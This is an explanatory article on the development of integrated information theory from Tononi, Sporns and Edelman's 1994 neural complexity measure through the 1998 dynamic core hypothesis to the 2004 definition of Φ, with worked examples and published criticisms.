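# The origins of integrated information theory, 1994 to 2004

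## Background and the 1994 measure of neural complexity

Integrated information theory is a theory of consciousness that the psychiatrist and neuroscientist Giulio Tononi published in 2004. It holds that a system is conscious to the degree that it integrates information, and it expresses that degree as a number, Φ (the Greek letter phi). Most of the ideas behind the theory are older. Tononi and two colleagues developed the first of them in 1994, when they proposed a measure of brain organisation called neural complexity. In 1998 Tononi and one of those colleagues, Gerald Edelman, proposed the dynamic core hypothesis, which concerns which brain activity underlies consciousness.

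All three proposals address the question of how a brain made of specialised parts can act and experience as a unified whole. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has many specialised areas. Some of its visual areas respond mainly to colour and others mainly to motion, and a stroke can destroy a person's perception of movement while leaving colour vision largely intact. Yet someone catching a red ball sees its colour and movement together, as one object, and reaches for it in one coordinated action. Neuroscientists call the specialisation *functional segregation* and the joint working of the specialised areas *functional integration*. No central area is known that combines all the results and controls the response.

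### The Neurosciences Institute

Tononi came to this question from sleep research. According to his curriculum vitae (2024), he completed a medical degree, a residency in psychiatry and a doctorate on the regulation of sleep, all in Pisa, before a fellowship in 1990 at The Neurosciences Institute, then in New York and from 1993 in San Diego. Edelman, who had founded the institute and ran it, had shared the 1972 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for working out the chemical structure of antibodies, and had then turned to studying the brain. The third member of the group, Olaf Sporns, was a computational neuroscientist who had studied under Edelman.

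Edelman's theory of neuronal group selection borrowed an idea from immunology. The body produces an enormous variety of antibodies and multiplies the ones that happen to bind to an invader, rather than designing a new antibody for each one. Edelman proposed that brains work in a similar way. In his theory, genes do not fix the brain's wiring in detail, so development leaves every animal with many different groups of neurons. Experience then strengthens the connections of the groups whose activity suits the animal's situation. To explain how the selected groups cooperate, Edelman added *reentry*, the continual two-way signalling between brain areas along many parallel connections. Feedback in the engineering sense instead uses a single loop to return an error signal that corrects an output. Edelman held that reentry synchronizes the activity of distant brain areas without a central controller.

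That account described a mechanism but included no way to measure how far a given network combines specialisation with unity. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1994) set out to provide one in *A measure for brain complexity*.

### Entropy, mutual information and integration

The measure uses the mathematics of information, which is easiest to follow with coins. *Entropy*, written H, is the uncertainty about which state a system is in. If the possible states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

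H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the answer comes out in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since heads is usually a safe guess, and a coin with two heads has none. Two fair coins tossed separately have 2 bits between them.

Now glue the two coins together so that they always land the same way up. Each coin is still uncertain by 1 bit, but the pair is also uncertain by only 1 bit, because one coin reveals the other. *Mutual information* captures the difference:

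MI(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(AB)

The mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit for the glued coins and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits for the separate coins. Partial dependence gives a value in between. If the second coin matches the first nine times in ten, the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

*Integration*, I(X), extends the same subtraction to any number of elements. It is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole:

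I(X) = Σ H(xᵢ) − H(X)

It is zero when all the elements are independent. In a brain, the elements would be neurons or groups of neurons, and their states would be their levels of activity.

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman wanted a measure of brain organisation that would be low when the elements of a system act independently, low when they all do the same thing, and high in between. Neither entropy nor integration is enough by itself, because entropy is highest in the first case and integration is highest in the second, where a hundred neurons carry no more information than one.

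### How neural complexity works

Their solution was to look at groups of every size. *A measure for brain complexity* expresses segregation as the relative independence of small subsets of the system, and integration as a marked departure from independence in large ones. To calculate neural complexity, C_N, for a system of n elements, one takes every subset of one element and works out its mutual information with all the remaining elements, then averages the results. One does the same for every subset of two elements, of three, and so on up to half the system, and adds up the averages:

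C_N(X) = Σ (k = 1 to n/2) ⟨MI(Xₖ ; X − Xₖ)⟩

Here Xₖ is a subset of k elements, X − Xₖ is the rest of the system, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all subsets of size k. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either part. A subset therefore contributes a lot only if it can take many different states and those states make a difference to the rest of the system.

Four units, each on or off with equal probability, illustrate the measure. If the units are independent, the mutual information between any subset and the rest is zero, so C_N is zero. If all four are copies of a single coin flip, any subset shares exactly 1 bit with the rest, so C_N is 2 bits, 1 from the single units and 1 from the pairs.

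Suppose instead that units 1 and 2 are copies of one coin, and units 3 and 4 are copies of another. Each single unit still shares 1 bit with the rest, because one other unit copies the same coin. There are three ways to cut the system in half. The cut between the two pairs gives 0 bits because the pairs are independent, while each of the other two cuts splits both pairs and gives 2 bits. The average is 4/3, so C_N is 1 + 4/3 = 7/3.

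So two separate pairs score higher than four united copies, although nothing connects one pair with the other, because C_N averages over cuts. The cut between the pairs gives 0 bits but counts for only a third of the average at that size, and the other two cuts, with 2 bits each, more than make up for it.

A system can score high without splitting into independent parts, though. In a fourth system, unit 1 shows the result of one coin toss, unit 2 shows the result of another, and units 3 and 4 both show whether the two results match. Every cut through this system gives at least 1 bit, and it scores higher than the separate pairs.

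| Four binary units | I(X) | Average MI, one unit against three | Average MI, two against two | C_N | C_N, all-sizes formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four copies | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3/2 |
| Two separate pairs | 2 | 1 | 4/3 | 7/3 | 5/3 |
| Two coins and their match, shown twice | 2 | 1 | 5/3 | 8/3 | 11/6 |

The last column reflects a second convention, common in the literature, which builds C_N from integration and sums over all subset sizes. Barnett, Buckley and Bullock (2010), in *A Graph Theoretic Interpretation of Neural Complexity*, write it as

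C_N = Σ (k = 1 to n − 1) [ (k/n) I(X) − ⟨I(Xₖ)⟩ ]

If integration grew in proportion to subset size, every term would be zero. C_N is large when small subsets have much less than their proportional share of the system's integration, so that most of the dependence appears only in large subsets. When n is even, this version counts the middle subset size at half weight. For the four systems here, the values are slightly smaller and their order is the same.

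In *A probabilistic study of neural complexity* (2009), the mathematicians Jérôme Buzzi and Lorenzo Zambotti add up the average mutual information at every subset size from 0 to n and divide the total by n + 1. This division was unnecessary in the 1994 paper, which did not compare systems of different sizes. They prove that, with this adjustment, the complexity of two independent systems taken together is exactly the sum of their separate complexities. One pair of copies has a complexity of 1/3 of a bit, so two independent pairs have 2/3, and a hundred would have about 33 bits. A high C_N is therefore no evidence that the parts form a single system. Tononi's later Φ is based on the weakest link between parts instead of an average.

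A companion paper, *Approximate maximizers of intricacy functionals* (Buzzi and Zambotti, 2009), describes very large systems whose complexity is close to the maximum. Such a system has about half the entropy it could have. Almost all subsets smaller than half the system behave as if their elements were independent, and almost any subset larger than half is enough to determine the state of the whole. This is the most extreme form of the 1994 intuition about small and large subsets.

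They construct these systems by picking a sparse set of permitted states at random and making those states equally likely. A randomly chosen set of states can therefore have high complexity without serving any useful function, which counts against the measure. They leave open whether a process that follows local rules, as a growing brain must, could reach such high values.

### Simulated and real cortical wiring

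The 1994 paper used C_N to ask why the cortex has the wiring it has. In computer simulations of cortical areas, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman found high values of C_N with four features of real cortical anatomy:

- a high density of connections
- strong local connections, which bind cells into neuronal groups
- patchy connections between groups, in place of an even spread
- many reciprocal connections, in which two groups each send signals to the other

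The last of these is the anatomical basis of reentry, so the result suited Edelman's theory well.

In that study the researchers chose the wiring and then measured the complexity. Six years later, in *Theoretical Neuroanatomy*, Sporns, Tononi and Edelman (2000) searched for wiring that produced high complexity. They began with random networks of 32 nodes and 256 connections, about a quarter of the connections possible, then altered the wiring slightly, kept the variants with the highest complexity and repeated the process. The resulting networks had densely linked groups with sparser links between them. They resembled *small-world networks*, in which a node's neighbours tend to be connected to each other and any node can be reached from any other in a few steps. The group also randomly rewired published maps of the connections between cortical areas in cats and macaque monkeys, which nearly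 always lowered the complexity.

Random rewiring is a weak comparison, however. Nearly any orderly network might do better than its scrambled version, and brains have another reason to form clusters, since short connections use less tissue and energy than long ones. The result shows that cortical wiring scores well on C_N, but not that evolution favoured complexity as such. *Distance-dependent connectivity in the brain facilitates high dynamical and structural complexity* (2025) uses the same measure to look for an evolutionary benefit in how connections between brain regions depend on distance.

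Networks selected in this way may also not integrate much information. *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* (2016) credits the selection studies with producing modular networks like those anatomists observe, but argues that a purely modular network can integrate information only by synchronising as a whole, which is inefficient.

### The model behind the simulations

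These findings assume linear dynamics driven by Gaussian noise. Each unit's activity is a weighted sum of the activity of the units that connect to it, plus a random disturbance drawn from a bell curve. Real neurons have thresholds and saturate, and the model leaves all of that out. In exchange, the calculation becomes manageable. When the activity is Gaussian, entropy depends only on the covariance matrix Ω, the table of how strongly each pair of units varies together:

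H = ½ ln[(2πe)ⁿ |Ω|]

where |Ω| is the determinant of the matrix. One can then go from a wiring diagram to its covariances, and from there to C_N, without running the network at all.

The step from wiring to covariances contained a mistake. Barnett, Buckley and Bullock (2009), in *Neural complexity and structural connectivity*, traced it to an ambiguity in the original model, and in their 2010 paper Barnett and colleagues call it an error in the calculation of the covariance matrix. The mistake is easy to correct, but in the corrected model, where the network advances in discrete time steps, the complexity of a weakly coupled network depends on the fourth power of the connection strengths, so halving every connection cuts C_N to about a sixteenth. The three researchers judged this model unrealistic and probably not what the measure's inventors intended. They replaced it with one in which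 activity changes continuously.

In the continuous model, the main term of C_N for a weakly coupled network is

C_N ≈ (n + 1)/48 · Σ (i ≠ j) (Cᵢⱼ² + Cᵢⱼ Cⱼᵢ)

where Cᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit i to unit j. The first part of the sum counts every connection, and the second adds a bonus wherever a connection runs back the other way. Two excitatory connections of equal strength count for twice as much when they join the same two units in opposite directions as when they link different pairs one way. If one of the two excites and the other inhibits, they cancel. The next term in the approximation depends on loops and short cuts among three units, and Barnett and colleagues expect longer cycles to matter progressively less.

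The 1994 finding about reciprocal connections still holds after the correction, at least while coupling is weak. The finding about density now looks less interesting, because adding connections raises C_N almost automatically, so Barnett and colleagues recommend rescaling networks to a comparable overall strength before comparing them. They also recovered another 1994 result. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman had shown a peak in complexity for an invented pattern of covariances that faded with distance. In the continuous model, units arranged in a ring can produce a similar peak when the chance of a connection falls off with distance at an intermediate rate.

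### Limits of the measure

The most practical difficulty is the amount of computation required. A system of n elements can be cut into two parts in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is 7 for the four coins and more than two billion for a network of 32 nodes. According to the 2009 paper, the computation needed for the full calculation grows exponentially with the size of the system. For the paper's approximation it grows only polynomially, but the approximation is accurate only for weakly coupled systems, and nobody has shown that the cortex is one.

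C_N also depends only on how often each pattern of activity occurs, not on the order of the patterns. Shuffling the individual moments of a recording of brain activity would leave C_N unchanged, even though no brain could produce the shuffled sequence.

C_N also doesn't show which of two brain areas drives the other, because mutual information is symmetrical, meaning that A shares as much with B as B shares with A. Two areas with no connection between them will share information if a third area drives both. This matters for any claim about integration, because the parts of a system can be highly correlated without affecting one another, like loudspeakers playing the same broadcast.

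In 1996 Tononi, Sporns and Edelman extended the measure to a brain that receives signals from outside. Their *matching complexity* is the change in neural complexity that a stimulus causes, and it is high when the stimulus strengthens correlations that the network's wiring already tends to produce.

This was not a theory of consciousness. *A measure for brain complexity* presents its problem as one of perception and behaviour, and suggests also applying C_N to gene regulation and embryonic development. A high value was meant to describe how a system is organised, and did not imply that the system had experiences.

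## The 1998 Science paper and the dynamic core hypothesis

In *Consciousness and complexity*, published in *Science* on 4 December 1998, Tononi and Edelman (1998) asked what kind of brain activity could account for the general features of conscious experience. Their answer was the dynamic core hypothesis, which applied neural complexity to consciousness.

Much of the research on consciousness in the 1990s looked for its *neural correlates*, meaning brain areas or types of neuron whose activity changes when experience changes. A typical experiment presented a stimulus that the subject sometimes noticed and sometimes missed, and researchers looked for cells that responded only when the subject noticed it. Tononi and Edelman thought that a list of these areas and cells would not answer the main question, which was why firing in one part of the cortex should contribute to experience when similar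 firing in similar neurons elsewhere does not. They started instead with properties that every conscious experience has and asked which neural processes could have the same properties.

### Unity and variety

One of these properties is unity. A person cannot choose to see only the left half of a scene, or to see its shapes without its colours. Tononi and Edelman connected this with people's inability to make two separate conscious decisions within the same few hundred milliseconds, although people can easily combine one conscious task with a habit such as walking.

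The other property is variety, which they call *differentiation*. Each frame of a film gives a viewer a different experience, one of a vast number the viewer could have had in that fraction of a second. They consider an experience informative because it rules out so many alternatives. The idea comes directly from information theory, in which a message carries more information when it is one of many possible messages.

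Unity and differentiation correspond closely to functional integration and segregation, the two features that C_N combines. This match may be a little too convenient, because the measure came before the list of properties. Experience has other general features, such as a point of view and a flow in time, and starting from those might have led to a different kind of neural process.

### The two parts of the hypothesis

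According to the first part of the hypothesis, neurons contribute directly to conscious experience only while they belong to a *functional cluster*, a set of elements that interact much more strongly with each other than with the rest of the system. The cluster must extend across many brain areas and become highly integrated within hundreds of milliseconds. Tononi and Edelman expected to find it mainly in the thalamocortical system (the cortex, the thalamus beneath it and the connections between them), and they attributed the cluster's integration to reentry.

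The second part of the hypothesis is that the cluster must also be highly differentiated to sustain consciousness. It must have a large repertoire of activity patterns, and high complexity indicates that it does. A cluster that meets both conditions is a *dynamic core*.

The core is called "dynamic" because its membership changes. The review *On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics* points out that the definition deliberately avoids naming a fixed set of brain areas. The same neurons could belong to the core at one moment and not the next, even if they fired at the same rate throughout. This would help explain why damage to one part of the thalamocortical system often leaves a person conscious, an observation that *Sleep Neuroimaging and Models of Consciousness* includes among the grounds for the hypothesis.

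The time limit matters too, because over several minutes almost any part of the brain can influence almost any other, so the whole brain would look like one cluster. Over a few hundred milliseconds, only some regions interact quickly and strongly enough to form one. In 1997 Tononi, Edelman and a colleague simulated part of the thalamocortical system and found that reentry could produce a temporary cluster with a sharp boundary, even though the wiring had no such boundary. When they weakened the interactions past a certain threshold, the cluster collapsed suddenly.

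### Measuring a cluster

To test the hypothesis, researchers need a way to tell where a cluster ends. Tononi, McIntosh and colleagues (1998), in *Functional Clustering*, had proposed one earlier that year. Their *cluster index*, CI, divides the integration within a subset by the mutual information between the subset and everything else:

CI(Xₖ) = I(Xₖ) / MI(Xₖ ; X − Xₖ)

An index near 1 means that the elements of the subset depend on each other about as much as they depend on the rest of the system. A much higher index indicates a functional cluster.

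This solves the problem of the two separate pairs, which together scored higher on C_N than four identical copies. Units 1 and 2 copy the same coin, so they have 1 bit of integration. They share no information with units 3 and 4, so their index is 1 divided by 0, which Tononi and colleagues count as infinite. Units 1 and 3 copy different coins, so they have no integration with each other. They share 2 bits with the rest, giving an index of 0. The index therefore identifies each original pair as a cluster, with a C_N of only 1 bit, compared with 7/3 bits for the four units together.

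| Four binary units | Highest CI, subsets of two | Highest CI, subsets of three | C_N of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | undefined (0/0) | undefined (0/0) | 0 |
| Four copies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Two separate pairs | infinite | 1 | 7/3 |
| Two coins and their match, shown twice | 1 | 1 | 8/3 |

No subset of the last system scores above 1, so the system has no internal boundary and its high C_N belongs to a single system.

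The 2 in the row for four copies is misleading, because all four units are interchangeable, so no three of them form a special group. Larger subsets contain more integration. Tononi and colleagues correct for this by comparing each subset with subsets of the same size in an artificial system where every pair of elements is equally correlated. After the correction, a system without clusters scores about 1 at every subset size.

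The index can also find clusters that ordinary correlations miss. In an example from the same paper, six units form two independent groups of three. Two units in each group are random, and the third is on only when those two differ. No two of the six units are correlated. The standard clustering methods the researchers tried did not find the groups, but the cluster index is infinite for both.

Brain data were harder to interpret. The researchers applied the index to positron emission tomography (PET) scans, which track blood flow, from eight people with schizophrenia and eight without as they did simple tasks with arrows and words. They first tested 25 sites where blood flow changed with the task. They found no boundary among these sites in either group and inferred that all 25 belonged to one larger cluster, though they had not analyzed the other regions it would include. In the people without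 schizophrenia, they did find a boundary among 11 other sites, separating six in the left hemisphere from five elsewhere, but they had selected those sites to demonstrate the method.

Each scan also took a minute, and the calculation relied on differences between people and between tasks, so the study could not have detected a cluster that forms and dissolves within a second. It showed that the index can be calculated from brain scans, but it did not find a dynamic core.

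### Split brains, deep sleep and seizures

The *Science* paper drew much of its evidence from neurology and sleep research. Surgeons have treated some cases of severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Afterwards both hemispheres remain active and each can control behaviour, but they can no longer combine information quickly. If such a patient sees one visual problem on the left and another on the right, each hemisphere can work on its own. People with intact brains tend to do worse, because they see both problems as one complicated scene.

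Tononi and Edelman could explain this as the division of one functional cluster into two. The operation leaves cortical neurons in place but removes a route by which they interact, so it separates the effects of interaction from those of activity. In experiments on cats, cutting the corpus callosum had impaired the synchronization of neurons across the hemispheres, but the neurons still responded to stimuli. It is harder to establish that a split-brain patient has two separate experiences, because researchers can observe only behaviour, and in most patients only the left hemisphere can speak.

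Sleep and seizures provide evidence about differentiation. In slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage, neurons in the cortex keep firing, but many of them fire together and then fall silent together. People woken from this stage often report no experience. In a generalised seizure, neurons throughout both hemispheres fire intensely and almost in unison, and the person loses consciousness.

The amount of brain activity cannot explain why consciousness is lost in both deep sleep and generalised seizures. *Consciousness and complexity* (Sarasso, Casali and colleagues, 2021), a review with the same main title as the 1998 paper, points out that the brain's energy use falls in deep sleep but rises in a generalised seizure. Tononi and Edelman proposed that activity varies too little in both states. It is widespread but stereotyped, so the brain has few distinct patterns available.

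A hundred units that all copy one coin have a C_N of 50 bits. The upper limit for a hundred binary units is 1,275 bits, which would require every subset of up to half the system to share as much information with the rest as its size allows. A seizure makes brain activity more uniform, though not as uniform as a hundred copies of one coin.

In 1998, Tononi and Edelman based this argument on how the recordings looked, and they offered it partly as a prediction. Complexity should be high in waking and in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, and low in deep slow-wave sleep and seizures. Sarasso and colleagues later found 182 studies that had applied complexity-related measures to human brain recordings in different states of consciousness, the earliest from 2005. Every study that compared consciousness with unconsciousness found higher complexity when people were conscious. Complexity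 was also high under ketamine, an anaesthetic that can leave people unresponsive but dreaming.

The prediction has a good record, but the studies used many different measures in place of C_N, and several of the reviewers had helped to develop one of those measures. The results also support the second part of the hypothesis much more than the first, because a recording can become less complex during sleep whether or not the waking brain contains a distinct cluster.

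### The binocular rivalry experiments

Tononi, Edelman and two colleagues also ran their own experiments using *binocular rivalry*, which occurs when each eye sees a different picture. The viewer's perception usually alternates between the two pictures every few seconds instead of blending them. Since the input to the eyes stays the same, brain activity that changes with these switches must be related to what the person perceives.

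The participants looked at a red vertical grating with one eye and a blue horizontal grating with the other. Each grating flickered at its own constant rate. Neurons that respond to a flickering image produce a rhythm at the same rate, so the researchers could use the rate as a tag to tell which grating a response belonged to. They recorded the responses with 148 sensors arranged around the head, using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the weak magnetic fields that electrical currents in neurons produce. During the recording, the participants reported which grating they were seeing.

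The experiment the group published in 1998 had seven participants. Many sensors picked up both tagged rhythms at all times, so a grating still drove activity in much of the brain even while the person was unaware of it. But at many of these sensors, including some over regions outside the visual cortex, the rhythm's power was 50 to 85 per cent lower when the person was unaware of the grating.

In a 1999 follow-up, the group examined *coherence*, the degree to which the rhythms at two sensors keep a steady relation to each other. When a person saw a grating, coherence at that grating's frequency rose markedly between distant sensors, both within and between hemispheres. The changes in power were statistically significant at several sensors, some of them over the temporal and frontal lobes. In *Tagged MEG measures binocular rivalry in a cortical network that predicts alternation rate* (2019),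 Bock, Fesi and colleagues used the same tagging method with ten participants. They too found that responses well beyond the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive most signals from the eyes, rose and fell with perception.

Awareness of an image went with stronger and more widespread responses to it in these experiments, but that does not show that the responses come from a dynamic core. Nobody calculated a cluster index for the participants' brains or measured the complexity of a cluster. Rivalry would also be an odd test of the complexity requirement. The participants were conscious throughout, so if the hypothesis is right, the core should have been highly complex whichever grating they saw.

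The increase in coherence is suggestive, but it may have a simpler explanation. Two areas that each follow the same flickering grating will show coherent activity even if they exchange no signals. If awareness strengthens the response in both areas, the shared rhythm will stand out more clearly from the background and the measured coherence will rise. Summarizing the research in *Consciousness Integrated and Differentiated*, Tononi called the MEG results "consistent with the notion of a dynamic core", and they support no stronger conclusion.

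### What the hypothesis leaves open

Under the hypothesis, neurons contribute to consciousness *only if* they belong to a suitable cluster, and that cluster must be complex. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A computer network or an economy might contain tightly interacting groups with a large repertoire of states, and the hypothesis leaves open whether such groups are conscious. It also sets no threshold for the cluster index or for complexity, so a doctor couldn't use it to determine whether an unresponsive patient with an intermediate score is conscious.

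The boundary of the core is also uncertain. Tononi and colleagues note that a large cluster can contain smaller and tighter ones. A small group of neurons might have the highest cluster index in the brain but low complexity, while a larger group around it has a lower index and much higher complexity. The hypothesis favours the larger group, but it has no rule for trading cluster index against complexity. *Functional Clustering* also leaves open whether several clusters can exist at once in a healthy person. If they can, and more than one is complex, it is unclear whether that person would have one experience or several.

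The core is also hard to identify in practice. Estimating entropy and mutual information takes many samples from a system whose statistics stay the same, but the core is supposed to change from one moment to the next. A recording short enough to capture a single core may contain too little data to locate its boundary, and one long enough to give reliable estimates may cover dozens of different cores. The number of subsets is another obstacle, as it is for C_N. Tononi and colleagues could check all of them only in systems of up to one or two dozen elements.

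The most basic problem is that the cluster index, like C_N, cannot distinguish causal interaction from correlation. Tononi and colleagues acknowledged that doing so requires further assumptions or an experiment that intervenes in the system.

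## How the 2004 paper defines and calculates Φ

The dynamic core hypothesis had separate conditions for the boundary of a cluster and for its complexity. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, combined them in a single quantity, Φ, which measures how much information a set of elements can integrate. Comparing the Φ of different sets shows where the boundaries lie. The calculation also relies on interventions in the system instead of observed correlations.

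### The photodiode and the camera

Two thought experiments motivate the definition. In the first, a person watches a blank screen that switches on and off, and says "light" or "dark". A photodiode, a simple light sensor, faces the same screen and beeps when it is on. Both can tell light from dark, but presumably only the person sees anything. Tononi attributes the difference to the number of states each could be in. The photodiode has two, so entering one of them generates 1 bit of information. The person has an immense number, so seeing plain light rules out far more alternatives, whether or not the person thinks of them. The 1998 *Science* paper used film frames to illustrate how many there are.

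The second thought experiment shows why a large repertoire is not enough. The sensor chip of an idealised one-megapixel camera is a collection of a million photodiodes with 2^1,000,000 possible states, or a million bits. It too would enter a different state for every film frame. But the photodiodes do not affect each other. If someone cut the chip into single photodiodes, the camera would work exactly as before, whereas disconnecting the parts of a brain that support consciousness from each other is disastrous.

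The photodiode example also predates the 2004 paper. A photodiode appears in the title of Tononi's 2003 book, *Galileo e il fotodiodo* ("Galileo and the photodiode"). The camera argument starts from the intuition that cameras are not conscious, and the proposed explanation is that their photodiodes don't interact. But cameras also have no goals and no bodies, so the intuition doesn't show that they lack consciousness because they lack integration.

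### The calculation step by step

The measure dates back to a short article, Tononi's *Information measures for conscious experience* (2001). In *Recipes for machine consciousness*, an abstract written while that article was in press, Tononi still called the quantity "complexity" and based it on the information that two parts of a subset can exchange. Tononi and Sporns (2003), in *Measuring information integration*, set out the method that the 2004 paper uses, including the symbol Φ. It has seven steps:

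1. Choose a subset S of the system's elements.
2. Split S into two parts, A and B. Such a split is a *bipartition*.
3. Replace the outputs of A with independent random noise, so that A sends out every possible pattern equally often. Then measure the mutual information between the noise and the response of B. This is the *effective information* from A to B, written EI(A→B).
4. Do the same in the other direction and add the two results: EI(A⇄B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A).
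5. Repeat this for every bipartition of S, and divide each total by the maximum entropy of A or of B, whichever is smaller. The bipartition with the lowest result is the *minimum information bipartition*, the weakest link in S.
6. Go back to the undivided effective information across the weakest link. That value is Φ(S).
7. Repeat the procedure for every subset of two or more elements. Discard those with a Φ of zero and those that lie inside a larger subset with a higher Φ. The remaining subsets are *complexes*, and the one with the highest Φ is the *main complex*.

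The noise in step 3 separates causation from correlation. Two loudspeakers playing the same broadcast have high mutual information, but scrambling the output of one has no effect on the other, so the effective information between them is zero. Noise also reveals connections that the system isn't currently using. Two units might stay silent for hours and have no mutual information, although either would respond if the other became active. Effective information includes these possible effects, as well as indirect effects of A on B through elements outside S.

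This makes Φ hard to measure in a living brain, because a researcher would have to make half of a subset produce every possible pattern of activity and record how the other half responded. The definition also gives every pattern equal weight, including patterns the brain would never produce on its own. In an appendix, Tononi mentions that complexes could instead be defined through ordinary mutual information, using the random variation already present in an isolated system. That version would be easier to apply to recordings but would bring back the problem of common causes.

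The division in step 5 corrects for the size of the parts. In each direction, effective information cannot exceed the maximum entropy of the smaller part. For a single binary unit the limit is 1 bit, so splitting one unit from the rest gives at most 2 bits over both directions, however large the set. Without the correction, no set of binary units could have a Φ above 2 bits.

Suppose that a set of eight binary units has 2 bits of effective information across any split that isolates one unit, and 4 bits across a split into two groups of four. The corrected values are 2/1 = 2 for the first kind of split and 4/4 = 1 for the second. If no other split has a lower corrected value, the split into fours is the weakest link and Φ is 4 bits. According to the appendix, the weakest link usually cuts a set in half. Oddly, the correction allows Φ to be larger than the effective information across some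 other split of the same set, as in this example, where Φ is 4 bits but isolating one unit gives only 2.

Because step 4 adds the two directions, a system can also have a positive Φ when influence runs only one way. In one example from the 2004 paper, four elements form a chain in which each influences only the next, and the chain is a complex with a Φ of 10 bits. The current version of the theory, which *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (2026) describes, still compares a whole system with the same system cut into parts, but a cut can now remove connections in one direction only. A one-way chain then has a Φ of zero, because one of the available cuts removes only backward connections, and the chain has none.

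### Two separate pairs

The simplest complex consists of two binary units that copy each other. Two units can be split in only one way. Noise in the first unit determines the state of the second, which gives 1 bit, and noise in the second determines the state of the first, which gives another. Φ is therefore their sum, 2 bits.

Now take two such pairs with no connection between them. C_N rated a similar arrangement of coins above four identical copies, but Φ depends on the weakest cut alone:

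| Subset | Weakest link | Φ in bits | Complex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units 1 and 2 | between 1 and 2 | 2 | yes |
| Units 3 and 4 | between 3 and 4 | 2 | yes |
| One unit from each pair | between the two units | 0 | no |
| Any three units | between the complete pair and the third unit | 0 | no |
| All four units | between the two pairs | 0 | no |

The result is two complexes, each with a Φ of 2 bits, and no larger complex. The two tie for the highest Φ, so neither is the sole main complex.

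If a weak connection joined the pairs and gave the four units together a Φ of 1 bit, each pair would still be a complex, because the larger set would have a lower Φ. The four units together would also be a complex. An element can therefore belong to several complexes.

### The cost of checking every cut

C_N requires every cut of the whole system. Φ requires every cut of every subset, which for n elements comes to

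(3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1) / 2

Calculating Φ exhaustively means testing every cut of every subset of elements. That takes 25 cuts for 4 elements, 3,025 for 8 and about 1.7 billion for 20, with each extra element roughly tripling the number. Each cut needs a calculation in both directions. Tononi and Sporns searched all the subsets and cuts of an eight-element network. For the 32-node networks of the earlier work on cortical wiring, calculating Φ would take more than 900 trillion cuts, over 400,000 times as many as C_N.

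Later versions of Φ were also difficult to compute. In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, Tegmark (2016) still described the available methods as computationally unfeasible in practice.

### A simple network with unlimited Φ

Edelman, who had helped to develop the first two proposals, became a critic of the third. With Anil Seth, Eugene Izhikevich and George Reeke, Edelman examined Φ and two other measures in *Theories and measures of consciousness* (2006). They constructed a network of n units in which every unit receives the same input:

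xᵢ(t + 1) = Σ (j = 1 to n) 2ʲ f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is the state of unit i at time t, and f is +1 if the state is zero or positive and −1 if it is negative. So unit 1 sends +2 or −2 to every unit, including itself, unit 2 sends +4 or −4, unit 3 sends +8 or −8, and so on.

With three units, the sign of unit 3 determines the sign of the total, because 8 is more than 2 + 4. After one step, all three units have that sign. After two steps, they are all at +14 or all at −14, and they stay there.

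The calculation of Φ splits units 1 and 2 from unit 3. Noise in the first two makes their combined signal −6, −2, +2 or +6, equally often. The state of unit 3 shows which of these four totals it received, so the effective information is 2 bits. In the other direction, unit 3 sends +8 or −8, which gives 1 bit, for a total of 3 bits.

The same reasoning applies to a network of any size. Different sets of powers of two always have different sums, as in binary numbers, so k noisy units always transmit k bits. For any split of a network of n units, the bits transmitted in the two directions add up to n, so the whole network has a Φ of n bits and is the main complex. A thousand units would have a Φ of 1,000 bits, even though they all end up in the same state within two steps.

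The proof depends on where the noise enters, which the definition leaves unclear. Tononi replaces the elements of A with noise sources in one place and injects noise into their outgoing connections in another. If the noise replaces the current states of A, those states are independent of the current states of B, so Φ is zero for every network that advances in time steps. Seth and colleagues therefore assumed that the noise enters along the connections.

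A supporter of the theory could accept the result so far. Φ measures what a system can do when someone perturbs it, and this network responds differently to every pattern of noise, even though it does nothing interesting by itself.

### Different variables, different values

The second part of the criticism is harder to answer. The units affect each other only through their signs, so one can describe the same network by those signs alone, using vᵢ = f(xᵢ):

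vᵢ(t + 1) = f( Σ (j = 1 to n) 2ʲ vⱼ(t) )

The two descriptions produce identical behaviour from the same starting point. But each unit now has only two states, and all the units on one side of a split respond identically, so together they can carry only 1 bit. Φ therefore cannot exceed 2 bits, however many units there are. The thousand-unit network has a Φ of 1,000 bits under one description and at most 2 bits under the other.

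A further problem is that Φ for continuous variables depends on how finely an observer divides them. Seth and colleagues considered two strongly coupled oscillators that quickly fall into step, so that the position of one in its cycle gives the position of the other. If an observer divides the cycle into 8 equal intervals, the effective information is 3 bits in each direction. With 1,024 intervals it is 10 bits, and Φ grows without limit as the intervals shrink.

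*Differential entropy*, a version of entropy for continuous variables, depends on the unit of measurement. For an oscillator with a period of one second, it is 0 bits when time is measured in seconds and about 10 bits when measured in milliseconds. It can also be negative, and the correction in step 5 makes no sense when the divisor is zero or negative.

The simulations in the 2004 paper also use continuous variables, but they avoid infinite values by giving every unit some background noise. The injected noise has a magnitude of 1 and the background noise a magnitude of 0.00001, which is meant to emphasise the effect of the connections. For a single one-way connection between two units, reducing the background noise to a tenth adds about 3.3 bits of effective information. The Φ values in these simulations therefore depend partly on a noise level that the modeller chose.

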